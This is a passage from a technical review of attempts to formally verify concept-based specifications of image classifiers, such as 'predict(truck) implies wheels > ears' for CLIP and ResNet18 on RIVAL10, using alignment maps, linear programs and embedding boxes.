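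Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that RIVAL10's test set overlaps with ImageNet, on which the encoder trained, so the results below may be somewhat better than they would be on photographs the encoder hadn't seen.

### How well the map fits

Mangal and colleagues fitted the alignment map on RIVAL10's training images. On the test images, the map had a mean squared error of 0.963 and a coefficient of determination, R², of 0.786. R² is the share of the variation in CLIP's embeddings that the map reproduces, so it fails to reproduce about 21 per cent.

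Mangal and colleagues describe their map's error as low and its R² as high, but the two figures probably give the same information. A squared error can only be judged against the variance of the target. Moayeri and colleagues, whose fitting procedure Mangal and colleagues followed, first rescale embeddings to a variance of 4.5. With that variance, an R² of 0.786 implies an error of 4.5 × (1 − 0.786) = 0.963, exactly the reported figure. The same relation holds for a second map, which Hu and colleagues fitted from an earlier layer of ResNet18. Its R² of 0.749 implies an error of about 1.13, and they report 1.128.

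An R² of 0.786 compares well with the maps of Moayeri and colleagues, many of which scored above 0.6. But R² summarises all directions in CLIP's space, while wheels > ears depends on only one, the difference between the two concept vectors (each scaled to length 1), so the map could fit well overall but poorly along that direction. A more informative figure would be the share of test images on which each predicate has the same truth value with and without the map.

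R² can also be high partly because the map separates the classes. In CLIP's space, photographs of trucks resemble each other more than they resemble photographs of frogs. A map that sent every truck to CLIP's average truck and every frog to CLIP's average frog would therefore reproduce some of the variation, but it would carry no information about which trucks have visible wheels. Measuring how much the real map adds would require comparing its R² with that of this class-average map.

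Mangal and colleagues show two photographs on which the alignment fails. CLIP correctly classifies the first as a plane, but ResNet18 classifies it as a ship. When CLIP's zero-shot classifier receives ResNet18's converted embedding instead of CLIP's own, it also outputs "ship". The second shows a ship, which CLIP classifies correctly but ResNet18 labels "frog". Given the converted embedding, CLIP's classifier also labels it "frog".

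Mangal and colleagues take these images as evidence that the spaces are not faithfully aligned. Hu and colleagues assume that the map is of high quality and use a ship with the same outcome as an example of an error in ResNet18's encoder. The mismatch alone does not show which description is right. The converted embedding reproduces ResNet18's own mistake rather than an unrelated one, which suggests that the map preserves some real information about the classifier, but two images are only weak evidence.

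### Reading the satisfaction probabilities

Mangal and colleagues argue that errors in the map need not matter if the resulting rep is validated directly. For each class, they compute each predicate's satisfaction probability, which is the share of test images truly in that class on which the predicate holds. They reason that with an ideal rep, every sensible predicate would hold with probability 1, so consistently low values would indicate a poor rep.

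With CLIP alone, the probabilities for trucks were consistently high except for predicates that involve "text". Results for cars and the other classes were similar, and the alignment map produced the same general pattern. Hu and colleagues found that, for trucks that ResNet18 classifies correctly, metallic > tail often failed with the map, as did predicates such as text > tail and text > horns.

The target of 1 is too strict even for a perfect rep, because the 70 per cent rule allows exceptions. If a quarter of the trucks carry no lettering, text > horns need not hold for every truck.

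A low probability can also have different causes. CLIP may represent the concept badly, the captions may describe it badly, or the map from one space to the other may lose it. The classifier may also never have learned the concept, in which case rep is working properly and the low probability reflects a defect in the classifier. Mangal and colleagues treat low values as a sign of a poor rep, whereas Hu and colleagues conclude from the low values for "text" that the model has difficulty identifying text. Their conclusion doesn't follow, because the "text" predicates already fail with CLIP alone, without ResNet18. The more likely causes are CLIP, the caption "a photo of a text." and the 70 per cent rule.

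The predicate metallic > tail is different, because Mangal and colleagues mention only "text" as an exception for CLIP alone. If metallic > tail holds for CLIP alone but fails with the map, the problem is in the map or the classifier. A linear probe trained on ResNet18's embedding with RIVAL10's labels could help to tell which. If the probe detects "metallic" reliably, the embedding contains the information and the map loses it. If the probe also fails, the classifier probably does not encode the concept, at least not as a direction.

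High probabilities are also ambiguous, because a rep could achieve them by recognising the class rather than the concepts. A rep that gave every truck the same strengths, say 0.27 for wheels and 0.18 for ears, would satisfy wheels > ears on every truck, even one seen from above with no wheels in view. It would pass the validation test perfectly without detecting wheels. RIVAL10 makes this confusion easy because its concepts are closely tied to its classes. Moayeri and colleagues report that a linear classifier given only the 18 attribute labels predicts the class with 93.3 per cent accuracy.

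Some evidence suggests that real maps do better than this imaginary one. In the paper that introduced the map, Moayeri and colleagues sorted the photographs within single ImageNet classes. Among the photographs of American lobsters, those least similar to "red food" showed uncooked lobsters, so the score varied sensibly within the class. These are illustrative examples, though, and don't measure how reliably the score tracks a concept.

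They also measured how well the scores predict RIVAL10's attributes, using a ResNet-50 and an extended list of 28 attributes that includes colours. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random image with the attribute scores higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The overall AUROC was 0.8, with nearly perfect results for parts of objects and the worst results for colours. But the comparison runs across all ten classes, so a score that only separated trucks and cars from animals would do well on "wheels". RIVAL10's labels would allow a cleaner test, which is to check whether trucks with lettering score higher on "text" than trucks without it.

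Before attempting proofs, Mangal and colleagues keep only predicates that hold on more than 95 per cent of the training images. In their analysis of CLIP, this apparently left 37 of the 72 truck predicates and 32 of the 45 car predicates. Only 12 of the truck predicates involve "text", so at least 23 others must have missed the threshold, and many of the values described as "consistently high" must be below 95 per cent. The filter is a reasonable protection against a bad rep. But if ResNet18 had never learned to represent wheels, the wheels predicates would fail on many images and the filter would discard them, even though a tester would most want to see them.

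### Do two captions share a scale?

A strength predicate compares two cosines for the same photograph. This comparison makes sense only if a cosine of 0.25 indicates the same strength for "metallic" as it does for "tail", which the construction doesn't guarantee. One caption may score higher than another on nearly every image, perhaps because its wording is closer to that of a typical web caption.

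AUROC cannot detect the problem, because it compares different images on the same concept. Adding 0.1 to the "tail" score of every image would not change the AUROC for "tail", but it might make metallic > tail false for every image.

When they search for images, Moayeri and colleagues compare each concept's score with that concept's own average, rather than comparing raw scores between concepts. To find a dog on a beach at sunset, they require each concept's score to be a set number of standard deviations, for instance three, above its average.

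Comparing scores relative to their averages instead of directly can reverse a predicate. Suppose "metallic" averages 0.20 over a collection and "tail" averages 0.24, and an image of a truck scores 0.25 for "metallic" and 0.26 for "tail" (the numbers are invented). By the raw scores, "tail" is stronger. Relative to the averages, "metallic" is stronger, at 0.05 above its average compared with 0.02 for "tail". Hu and colleagues found that for trucks, metallic > tail often failed, while tail > beak often held even though there was no reason to expect it. A "tail" score that is high in general would fit these results, but they suggest that other things in the images and dependencies between the concepts could be responsible. And if the captions alone caused the problem, metallic > tail should also fail with CLIP alone.

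Correcting the scale would not make proofs harder. Let m be the average embedding over some reference collection, and let u₁ and u₂ be the two concept vectors, scaled to length 1. The corrected predicate is

(z − m) · u₁ > (z − m) · u₂

This is still a linear inequality in z, with a constant added, but it now holds when metal exceeds its usual level by more than tails exceed theirs. The usual levels depend on the collection. In a collection of only trucks, for example, an ordinary truck is no more metallic than usual.

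*Hide and Seek* (2026), which compares encoders for scoring concepts, also recommends a similar correction. Its preferred settings subtract a mean from the embeddings and make the concept vectors orthogonal (at right angles to each other), whereas Mangal and colleagues do neither.

### What image-text encoders get wrong

Vision-language models (VLMs) are known to handle negation poorly. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) built NegBench, a benchmark with 79,000 examples, and found that VLMs often did no better than chance. One of its tasks is to pick the right caption for an image when some captions state what the image does not include. Special training helps only in part, raising the accuracy of one CLIP variant on this task from 35.3 to 40.8 per cent in *HANCLIP* (2026).

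One cause is the training data. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7 per cent of the captions contain a negation. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds that a training batch rarely contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", so a model has few chances to learn the difference. The problem persists in larger CLIP models and in SigLIP, a later encoder with the same two-part design.

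Con_spec largely avoids this weakness because it applies "not" outside the captions. The formula "not (ears > wheels)" needs only the ordinary captions for ears and wheels. The weakness would return if someone put the logic in the caption, as in "a photo without ears". Mangal and colleagues' compound concepts, such as "wheels and metallic", come closer to this but involve no negation.

Compound captions pose a different problem, called binding, which is keeping track of which property belongs to which object. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) reports that for a picture of a red car next to a blue dog, models like CLIP score "a blue car and a red dog" nearly as high as the correct caption, and sometimes higher. Strong models perform near chance on two benchmarks that test binding. The paper argues that this is partly because the training objective barely rewards correct binding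 at web scale.

This matters for the stop-sign rule. As separate concepts, "red" and "octagonal" can both be strong in a photograph of a red car parked beside an octagonal window. Using a single concept, "red octagon", solves this only if the encoder can bind the colour to the shape, which these models do badly.

Sentence order in long captions also affects the score. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reports that swapping the first two sentences of detailed image descriptions reduced image-text matching performance for all four encoders tested. The largest drop was 8.5 per cent, for SigLIP2. This effect should not apply to the single short phrases that Mangal and colleagues use, but it is a reason not to replace "octagonal" with a paragraph defining an octagon.

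CLIP is also sensitive to changes in the image. Hu and colleagues found that the version used in the RIVAL10 study had a robust accuracy of only 14.8 per cent under changes in brightness. If a change in brightness can alter the class CLIP assigns, it can presumably also alter which of two concepts CLIP ranks higher.

Mangal and colleagues expect rep to improve as VLMs grow and train on more data, but the evidence on newer encoders is mixed. *Hide and Seek* reported a score of 0.633 for SigLIP and 0.409 for CLIP on CelebA, a set of face photographs (higher is better). On COCO-Stuff, which shows everyday scenes, CLIP scored slightly higher than SigLIP, at 0.331 and 0.318. OpenCLIP-H, an openly trained version of the CLIP design, scored lower than CLIP on both datasets. Anyone writing specifications would do best to compare encoders on the concepts they plan to use.

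### Circles and octagons

Dankworth and Schwalbe object that caption similarity may confuse circles with octagons. This would be a serious problem for traffic signs, because round and octagonal signs mean different things. The objection is plausible, since the two words appear in similar captions and the shapes look alike from a distance, but Dankworth and Schwalbe don't test it.

Moayeri and colleagues had already tested whether models, through the alignment map, could identify simple drawn shapes as a circle, octagon, square, star or triangle. The models did far better than chance, which is evidence against the strongest form of the objection, that such an encoder has no usable representation of an octagon. But a model can beat chance on five shapes by recognising stars and triangles while still confusing octagons with circles. Drawings on a plain background are also easier to recognise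 than a weathered sign at the side of a road.

Mangal and colleagues anticipated this kind of problem in their 2024 paper and restrict verification to concepts that are well represented in the VLM. This policy is sound, but their validation test is not enough to identify those concepts. High satisfaction probabilities for octagonal > ears and octagonal > wings would not show that the encoder can distinguish an octagon from a circle. The test would have to include octagonal > circular, on photographs of both kinds of sign. If the concept fails, the policy requires giving up the stop-sign rule, at least with that encoder. A linear probe would then be the natural replacement, though it would need some labelled signs.

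Dankworth and Schwalbe also object to the use of a single layer, because simple visual concepts may be clearer in earlier layers and fade later on. This objection is less fundamental. The method allows any division of the network into encoder and head, and the map that Hu and colleagues fitted from an earlier layer had nearly as high an R² as the original. However, an earlier division leaves more layers in the head, and a proof has to cover all of them.

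## How can a specification be proved or refuted?

Proving "predict(truck) implies wheels > ears" means showing that the input scope contains no image for which the classifier predicts "truck" and ears are at least as strong as wheels. A direct search would involve 150,528 input numbers and all 18 layers of ResNet18. Mangal and colleagues search through embeddings instead. For ResNet18, this turns the task into a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the constraints and the quantity to maximise are linear. Standard software solved each of their linear programs within a few seconds.

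### From images to embeddings

Their method rests on a theorem. Let B be the input scope and encoder(B) the set of embeddings of all the images in B. Let rep′ be the version of rep that starts from an embedding instead of an image. Then, for every Con_spec formula E:

(classifier, rep, B) satisfies E if and only if (head, rep′, encoder(B)) satisfies E

The proof works up from the elementary statements:

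1. The strength of a concept in an image x is cos(M·encoder(x) + d, v(con)). The image affects this number only through its embedding, so a strength predicate has the same truth value for the image and for the embedding.
2. The class scores are head(encoder(x)), so the same goes for predict(c).
3. The truth value of "not A", "A and B" or "A or B" depends only on the truth values of A and B. If the parts agree for the image and the embedding, the compound agrees too.
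4. Every image in B has its embedding in encoder(B), and every embedding in encoder(B) comes from some image in B. A formula is therefore true for all the images exactly when it is true for all the embeddings.

Step 1 depends on the alignment map. If rep scored ResNet18's inputs with CLIP's image encoder, two images with the same ResNet18 embedding could have different concept strengths, and the theorem would fail. When CLIP itself is the classifier, the same encoder is used to compute both the classes and the concept strengths, so an analogous theorem holds without an alignment map.

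The theorem removes the encoder from the formula, but the set encoder(B) still depends on it. Nobody knows how to describe the embeddings of all realistic truck photographs exactly, so in practice researchers replace encoder(B) with a simpler set, usually a box, which sets a lower and an upper bound on each coordinate of the embedding. If the box contains encoder(B), any specification proved for the whole box also holds for B.

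Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) used an earlier form of this reduction in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*. They examined a network from Audi that reads camera images and computes where an autonomous vehicle should go next. One requirement was that it never suggest steering to the far left when the road bends right. They trained a small second network to recognise right-hand bends from neuron values in a late layer of the first. They then searched those values, instead of images, for a case in which the second network detects a bend and the first suggests steering far left. They proved that no such case exists within bounds taken from highway data. They could not prove that the Audi network never suggests going straight on such a road, and they suspect that the main cause is the network itself.

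### Writing the search as a linear program

A solver looks for a counterexample, so the first step is to negate the specification. The negation of "predict(truck) implies wheels > ears" is "predict(truck) and not (wheels > ears)". The unknown is an embedding w with 512 components, which has to meet three sets of conditions:

- lowᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ highᵢ for each coordinate i, which keeps w inside the box.
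- score(truck) − score(k) ≥ 0 for each of the nine other classes k. Because ResNet18's head is linear, these are nine linear inequalities.
- z = Mw + d, which carries w into CLIP's space.

The remaining condition is that ears are at least as strong as wheels. Let u(ears) and u(wheels) be the two concept vectors scaled to length 1. Then the condition is

z · u(ears) / ‖z‖ ≥ z · u(wheels) / ‖z‖

The positive length ‖z‖ cancels, which leaves a linear inequality:

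z · u(ears) ≥ z · u(wheels)

To measure how badly a specification can fail, Mangal and colleagues maximise the difference between the two sides, which is the violation measure ε:

ε = z · (u(ears) − u(wheels))

If the largest possible ε is negative, wheels outrank ears wherever the classifier predicts "truck" in the box, so the specification holds. If it is positive, the solver has found a counterexample. A maximum of exactly zero needs further checking, because the constraints let "truck" tie with another class, whereas predict(truck) requires it to win outright. If no w meets the class constraints, the specification is vacuously true, but this cannot happen when the box contains the embedding of an image that the classifier labels "truck".

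Since z is an affine function of w, ε is too, so one can multiply out the alignment map in advance and reduce the comparison of wheels with ears to 512 coefficients and a constant. The remaining problem has 512 unknowns, each restricted to a range, and nine further inequalities. The size of the encoder doesn't affect this problem, which is why the same method works for CLIP.

### A truck, a cat and three boxes

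Suppose that embeddings have only two components, w₁ and w₂, and that the alignment map leaves them unchanged. Wheels has the direction (1, 0) and ears has (0, 1), so wheels > ears is true exactly when w₁ > w₂. The classifier has two classes:

score(truck) = w₁

score(cat) = w₂ − 0.2

The classifier predicts "truck" whenever w₂ − w₁ is less than 0.2. The specification "predict(truck) implies wheels > ears" requires w₂ − w₁ to be below 0 whenever it does. The specification therefore fails when w₂ − w₁ is between 0 and 0.2. At (0.5, 0.6), for example, the truck score is 0.5 and the cat score is 0.4, so the classifier predicts "truck" even though ears (0.6) are stronger than wheels (0.5).

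Whether the specification holds depends on how much of this band is in the scope:

| Scope | Largest w₂ − w₁ while "truck" wins or ties | Where | Specification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w₁ and w₂ both from 0 to 1 | 0.2 | Along the line w₂ = w₁ + 0.2 | Fails |
| w₁ from 0.6 to 1, w₂ from 0 to 0.7 | 0.1 | (0.6, 0.7) | Fails |
| w₁ from 0.7 to 1, w₂ from 0 to 0.6 | −0.1 | (0.7, 0.6) | Holds |

The classifier is the same in every row. The proof in the last row does not cover embeddings such as (0.65, 0.5), which satisfy the specification but lie outside the box.

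The violation measure describes the worst point in a scope and does not show how common failures are. Counterexamples fill 18 per cent of the unit square but only 1.8 per cent of the rectangle in the middle row, while the violation measure falls only by half.

Nor is the violation measure a difference between two cosines, because the length of z dropped out of the inequality:

ε = ‖z‖ × (cos(z, ears) − cos(z, wheels))

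The points (0, 0.2) and (0.8, 1) both have a violation of 0.2. At (0, 0.2), the cosine is 1 for ears and 0 for wheels, a gap of 1. At (0.8, 1), the cosines are 0.78 and 0.62, a gap of 0.16. Two cosines can differ by at most 2, but Mangal and colleagues report violations of about 6 in their largest boxes for CLIP, so vector length must account for part of those values.

The sign of ε is unaffected, so proofs remain valid, but comparisons of its size are less reliable. A larger box can allow longer vectors, which raises ε even if the ranking of the concepts gets no worse. One could instead check whether the cosine gap can reach some value t by adding the constraint ε ≥ t‖z‖. For t ≥ 0, this constraint is no longer linear but is still convex, and solvers also handle convex constraints well. Repeating the search with different values of t would find the largest gap.

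### Formulas with more parts

The number of linear programs needed to check a formula depends on its connectives. The specification "predict(truck) implies (wheels > ears and metallic > ears)" fails if either comparison fails, so checking it takes two linear programs, one for each comparison. If "or" replaces "and", a counterexample has to violate both comparisons, so a single program with both conditions is enough.

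Checking the reverse implication takes more computation. A counterexample to "wheels > ears implies predict(truck)" is an embedding where wheels outrank ears and some other class scores at least as high as "truck". Each of the nine other classes requires a separate program.

In general, one rewrites the negated specification as a list of alternatives, each a set of linear conditions that must all hold. The specification holds if none of the alternatives has a solution. The list can be very long, because twenty independent choices between two options give about a million alternatives. An integer linear program avoids listing them all by representing each choice with a variable that can only be 0 or 1. SCIP, the solver that Mangal and colleagues used, handles such variables and can often rule out many combinations at once.

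Nonlinear heads require similar choices. Many networks use the function ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If a lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, a variable s that is 0 or 1 makes y = ReLU(a) expressible in linear terms:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ U·s, y ≤ a − L·(1 − s)

With s = 1, these conditions force y = a, and with s = 0 they force y = 0. A head with a hundred such neurons needs a hundred such variables, and in the worst case the solver has to check every combination of their values. Cheng and colleagues used this type of encoding for the last layers of the Audi network.

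Other nonlinear functions cannot be split exactly into two straight pieces. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) describes a method that encloses each of these functions between linear bounds and computes what the bounds imply for the output. If the result is too loose for a proof, the method divides a neuron's range into parts and bounds each part separately. For ReLU the natural dividing point is 0, but for other functions the method also has to choose suitable points.

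Verifying such a head would not require a special tool for concepts. As long as the alignment map reads the concepts from the embedding, the difference between wheels and ears is a linear function of w (before division by ‖z‖), and one can add it to the head as an extra output. The result is an ordinary verification problem, with bounds on the inputs and conditions on the outputs. Plenty of software exists for such problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, with standard file formats for networks and specifications.

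### Choosing the box

A scope that includes every possible image is too large to be useful, because most lists of 150,528 numbers are noise. Mangal and colleagues found that verification over such a scope typically fails without yielding useful counterexamples. When Cheng and colleagues let every pixel take any value, their counterexamples were images without texture, which experts rejected.

Leaving out the box and allowing every embedding would not work either. Only the nine class constraints would then limit the violation, and they would do so only if the direction that separates wheels from ears, carried back into the classifier's embedding space, were a sum of non-negative multiples of nine vectors, namely the weights for "truck" minus the weights for each other class. This would be very unlikely in 512 dimensions, and without it the violation can grow without limit, so the choice of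 box matters a great deal. In the truck and cat example, the condition holds by construction because both directions are (1, −1), so the violation can never exceed 0.2.

Mangal and colleagues try four ways of setting the bounds for a class:

| Images used | Bounds for each coordinate |
| --- | --- |
| Training images of the class (for CLIP as the classifier) | The mean plus or minus 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations |
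| Images that ResNet18 assigns to the class | Minimum and maximum |
| Images that ResNet18 correctly assigns to the class | Minimum and maximum |
| Subsets of images that share a pattern of neuron values | Minimum and maximum within each subset |

Mangal and colleagues intend the boxes around the mean to contain many embeddings of real images, but it seems doubtful that they do. An image's embedding lies in the smallest box only if it is within a quarter of a standard deviation of the mean in all 512 coordinates. Measured in standard deviations, its distance from the mean is then at most a quarter of the typical (root-mean-square) distance. Even a box extending two standard deviations either side of the mean, which covers about 95 per cent of a normal distribution in each coordinate, would contain fewer than one image in ten billion if the coordinates were normal and independent. Real coordinates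 are correlated, so the true share is probably higher, but the paper does not report it.

Given the mean embedding for cars, an image generator guided by CLIP produced pictures with recognisable car features. This supports the claim that the centre of the box represents cars, but it is no evidence about the edges, where violations are largest.

A box from minimum to maximum contains every image used to build it, but how many new images it contains depends on how many were used. If n images set the bounds, a new image from the same source has a chance of at most 1/(n + 1) of exceeding the maximum in any one coordinate, and at most the same chance of falling below the minimum. Over 512 coordinates, it will therefore be outside the bounds in at most 1,024/(n + 1) coordinates on average. This limit is about half a coordinate for 2,100 images, roughly the number of training images per class in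 RIVAL10. For 100 images it is about ten, so a proof over the box would probably cover few new images.

Leaving out misclassified images can only shrink the box, and the largest violation in a box can never exceed the largest violation in a bigger box that contains it. A lower value in the smaller box is therefore no evidence that correct predictions go with the right concepts. Mangal and colleagues expect lower violations there because a model should satisfy more specifications where it predicts correctly, and that may be true.

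### Boxes from neuron patterns

A classifier may recognise some trucks in one way and others in another. To separate these groups, Mangal and colleagues use a method from *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019). The method looks for sets of neurons in a layer whose states, on (above zero) or off (at zero), together imply a certain prediction.

For instance, suppose a network's last hidden layer has two ReLU neurons, a and b, and its output scores are a − b for class 1 and b − a for class 2. If a is on (positive) and b is off (zero), the scores are a and −a, so the network predicts class 1 for every input with this activation pattern, however different the inputs look.

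In larger networks, a decision tree learns the patterns from data. The later tool described in *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) also allows conditions on neuron values, such as "neuron 7 is at most 1,388.8". Each path through the tree is a rule, and the tool keeps a rule only if all the training images that satisfy it have the same outcome. It then records the range of each pixel and neuron over these images and uses Marabou, a verification program, to try to prove that the prediction holds within those ranges.

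On a network for handwritten digits, Marabou took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5 that had twelve conditions and 4,332 supporting images. For a rule for the digit 2 with 917 supporting images, Marabou ruled out six of the nine other digits but timed out on the remaining three. When a proof fails, Prophecy narrows the ranges until they contain a single image. The proof is then certain to succeed, but it establishes no more than running the network on that image would.

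Mangal and colleagues take only the groups of images from this method. They draw a box around the embeddings in each group and check concept specifications there instead of class predictions. These boxes are tighter than one around the whole class, so the specifications are more likely to hold, but each box is based on fewer images.

### Corners without photographs

A box records the range of each coordinate but not how the coordinates vary together. If all embeddings lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the smallest box around them is the whole unit square, including the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are far from the data. The problem gets worse with more dimensions. If the embeddings fill a ball of radius 1, the corners of the smallest box around it are 1.4 from the centre in two dimensions and 22.6 in 512 dimensions.

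Linear programs tend to return points in these regions. If a linear program over a box has a solution, it has an optimal one at a vertex, where at least 512 of the constraints hold with equality. At most nine of these can be class constraints, so at least 503 of the 512 coordinates are at their minimum or maximum. By contrast, if each of the 1,024 bounds comes from a different photograph, about half of the 2,100 real photographs in a class are at an extreme in one coordinate, and the others in none.

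Cheng and colleagues also found that minimum and maximum values were often not enough for a meaningful proof, so in some cases they also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. For the embeddings on the diagonal, this difference is always 0, and adding the constraint w₂ − w₁ = 0 removes both empty corners. Such constraints are linear, so the problem remains a linear program. In the truck and cat example, however, w₂ − w₁ is the violation itself, so limiting it to the values in the data would assume the conclusion. With 512 coordinates, the difference between two neighbours is unlikely to match a concept so closely.

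Another option is to group the embeddings into clusters and use a separate box for each, as *Outside the Box* (2019) does to detect unfamiliar inputs. Checking a specification then takes one linear program per box. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (2022) defines similar sets of boxes with a margin around each. The margins would make the boxes cover more new images, but also more empty space.

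*VeriFlow* (2024) instead defines the scope by probability, using a model of the data distribution. In principle this could exclude the empty corners, but the paper reports that sampling from some parts of the model's internal space often produced examples unlike the data, even inside a region meant to hold the most probable ones. *VeriFlow* changes the shape of the distribution to reduce this effect.

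### What each result covers

A proof covers every image whose embedding lies in the box, including photographs not yet taken and images manipulated by an attacker. It guarantees nothing about images outside the box, so Cheng and colleagues combine it with a monitor that checks each embedding at runtime and warns if it falls outside. For a box in 512 dimensions, each check takes only 1,024 comparisons.

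The guarantee also depends on rep. Cheng and colleagues consider the case where a concept is on the left of the implication. If the detector for right-hand bends misses the bend in 3 per cent of all inputs, the proof doesn't cover those inputs, so it supports the requirement for only the other 97 per cent (provided that the examples used to train the detector are also safe). With "predict(truck)" on the left, an error in rep doesn't exclude any trucks from the proof, but the proof may show that the wheels score exceeds the ears score on an image where no wheels are visible.

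A counterexample from the solver is weaker evidence than a proof because it is an embedding, not an image. Under the theorem, it gives a counterexample for the classifier only if some image in B has that embedding. Otherwise it is spurious, meaning the specification fails in the box but may still hold for every image in the scope. Finding a suitable image would require inverting the encoder. Since the encoder maps 150,528 input numbers to only 512, some arrangement of pixels may well produce the embedding, but it need not form a recognizable picture.

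Mangal and colleagues say that violations were often due to noise in the scope, although they don't report how often. Some violations have a simpler explanation. The predicates were selected because they hold on more than 95 per cent of the training images, so they can fail on the rest. If wheels > ears holds on 96 per cent of 2,100 training trucks, it fails on 84. If ResNet18 labels any of those 84 photographs "truck", that photograph is a counterexample, and its embedding lies in the minimum-to-maximum box by construction. The specification then can't be proved over that box, or over any smaller box that still contains the training data.

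It therefore makes sense to check the formula on the photographs that define the box before running a solver. A photograph that fails is a real counterexample, at least relative to rep, and a person can look at it to judge whether the classifier, the concept score or the specification is at fault. If all the photographs pass but the solver still finds a counterexample, one can make small changes to a photograph to search for an actual image that violates the formula, as Dankworth and colleagues do in *Attack logics, not outputs*. An image found this way refutes the specification if it belongs to the scope, but failing to find one does not prove that the specification holds.

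## What has been proved so far?

In 2024, Mangal and colleagues published the first attempts to prove Con_spec specifications, in their RIVAL10 study. They tested two classifiers, CLIP with its zero-shot head and ResNet18, and reported results for two of the ten classes, truck and car. Every specification had the form "predict(class) implies one concept > another". They proved none for CLIP. For ResNet18 they found specifications that hold, but only in small regions, and three of those regions contain a single image.

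### A favourable selection

Mangal and colleagues attempted proofs only for predicates that passed their 95 per cent filter on the training images, since these are more likely to be meaningful and to hold. The attempts for CLIP therefore covered 37 specifications for truck and 32 for car. The published proof attempts don't cover the other eight classes, which account for 405 of the 522 candidate predicates.

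This selection makes failures more informative than successes. When a specification fails, one can't simply blame an unreasonable requirement, because the predicate had already held for nearly all real photographs of trucks. A proof only extends that result to the remaining embeddings in the box.

The selection also means that the results don't give a pass rate. Even if CLIP had satisfied all 37 selected truck specifications, that would not show that it satisfies truck specifications in general, because the solver was not run on the other 35 candidates, which had done worst on real images.

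### CLIP fails every time

CLIP's boxes extend 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations on either side of the class mean. The solver checked 69 specifications at each of the three sizes and found a counterexample in all 207 checks. The largest violation was around 0.3 in the smallest boxes and about 6 in the largest.

These two figures give a rough idea of how small a box would have to be for a proof. The violation is a linear function of the embedding. Without the class constraints, each extra standard deviation of width would therefore add the same amount to the largest violation. The class constraints can slow this growth as the box widens, but can't speed it up. (The point halfway between the worst point of a small box and the worst point of a large one meets the class constraints too, and it lies in the box of intermediate size.) A straight line through the two reported values therefore gives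 an upper limit for boxes smaller than 0.25 standard deviations:

slope = (6 − 0.3) / (2 − 0.25) ≈ 3.26

largest violation ≤ 0.3 − 3.26 × (0.25 − γ)

Here γ is the distance from the centre to each side, in standard deviations. At γ = 0 the limit is about −0.5, so a specification with these values holds at the mean embedding. The specification is provable in any box with γ below about 0.16, where the limit reaches zero. Individual specifications will differ, but slightly smaller boxes would probably have produced some proofs for CLIP. Such proofs would be of little use, because hardly any photograph has an embedding within 0.16 standard deviations of the mean in all 512 coordinates.

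Mangal and colleagues conclude that either CLIP has a problem or the scope is too permissive. They suggest checking a softer predicate that allows ears to exceed wheels by some tolerance. The tolerance would need independent justification, because setting it just above 0.3 on the grounds that the smallest boxes produced violations of 0.3 would guarantee success without showing anything new.

### ResNet18 and its boxes

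For ResNet18, Mangal and colleagues compared three ways of drawing boxes around the embeddings of real images:

| Images inside the box | Boxes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All images that ResNet18 assigns to the class | 1 per class | Highest violations |
| Only those it assigns correctly | 1 per class | Lower violations for every specification |
| Groups that share a neuron pattern | 11 for truck, 10 for car | Lowest violations overall |

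Much of this ordering was guaranteed, because shrinking a box can't raise its maximum violation. The more informative result is that different neuron-pattern boxes satisfied different specifications. Mangal and colleagues suggest that each box corresponds to a different scenario, with its own profile of concepts. This is plausible, since a network may well recognise a truck differently from the side and from the front, but confirming it would require looking at the photographs in each group.

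Three of the neuron-pattern boxes, two for truck and one for car, have a violation of zero for every specification. Mangal and colleagues explain that the lower and upper bounds of these boxes coincide in every coordinate, so each box contains only one valid input and the proofs are trivial. The exact zeros are a little odd, because two concepts almost never have exactly equal strengths in an image. A zero probably means only that the solver found no violation, in which case it doesn't show by how much the predicate holds. Besides these boxes, each class has nine others in which a proof could cover more than one image.

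Mangal and colleagues also compare individual specifications over the larger boxes. For trucks, rectangular > patterned had the lowest violation, so they suggest it is likely to hold when ResNet18 predicts "truck". They consider wheels > colored-eyes less likely to hold because its violation was high. But the violation measure describes the worst point in the box, not how often a predicate holds. Both predicates had already passed the 95 per cent filter, so they can't differ much in how often they hold on the training images.

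The captions may account for part of the gap. Without the class constraints, the largest violation in a box is

violation at the centre + Σ hᵢ·|aᵢ|

where hᵢ is half the width of the box in coordinate i. The vector a is the difference between the two concept vectors, carried back through the alignment map. If two captions are similar, their concept vectors are close together, a is short, and the violation stays low whatever the classifier has learned. For example, two vectors of length 1 differ by a vector of length 0.17 if they are 10 degrees apart, but by one of length 1 if they are 60 degrees apart. "Rectangular" and "patterned" both describe how an object looks, whereas wheels and coloured eyes have little in common. Ranking specifications by their violations could therefore partly be a ranking of captions by similarity.

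Computing time doesn't explain the shortage of proofs, since each linear program took only a few seconds on an ordinary server processor.

### Scope, classifier or concept score?

Mangal and colleagues see their results as showing that proofs are possible even for models as large as ResNet and CLIP, though only in small regions. They compare these proofs to local robustness proofs, which also hold only close to known inputs. They attribute many violations to noise in the scope, meaning embeddings that don't correspond to realistic images, but accept that some may reveal real problems in the model or the specification.

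The comparison with local robustness is fair only in terms of size. A small region in pixel space around a photograph of a truck contains only pictures that look like that truck, so a change of class there is clearly a classifier error. Nobody knows what the images that map into an embedding box look like, or whether any exist. Robustness must also fail in a large enough region, because the region will include pictures of other things. A concept specification needn't fail for that reason, because the condition predict(truck) excludes everything that the classifier assigns to another class.

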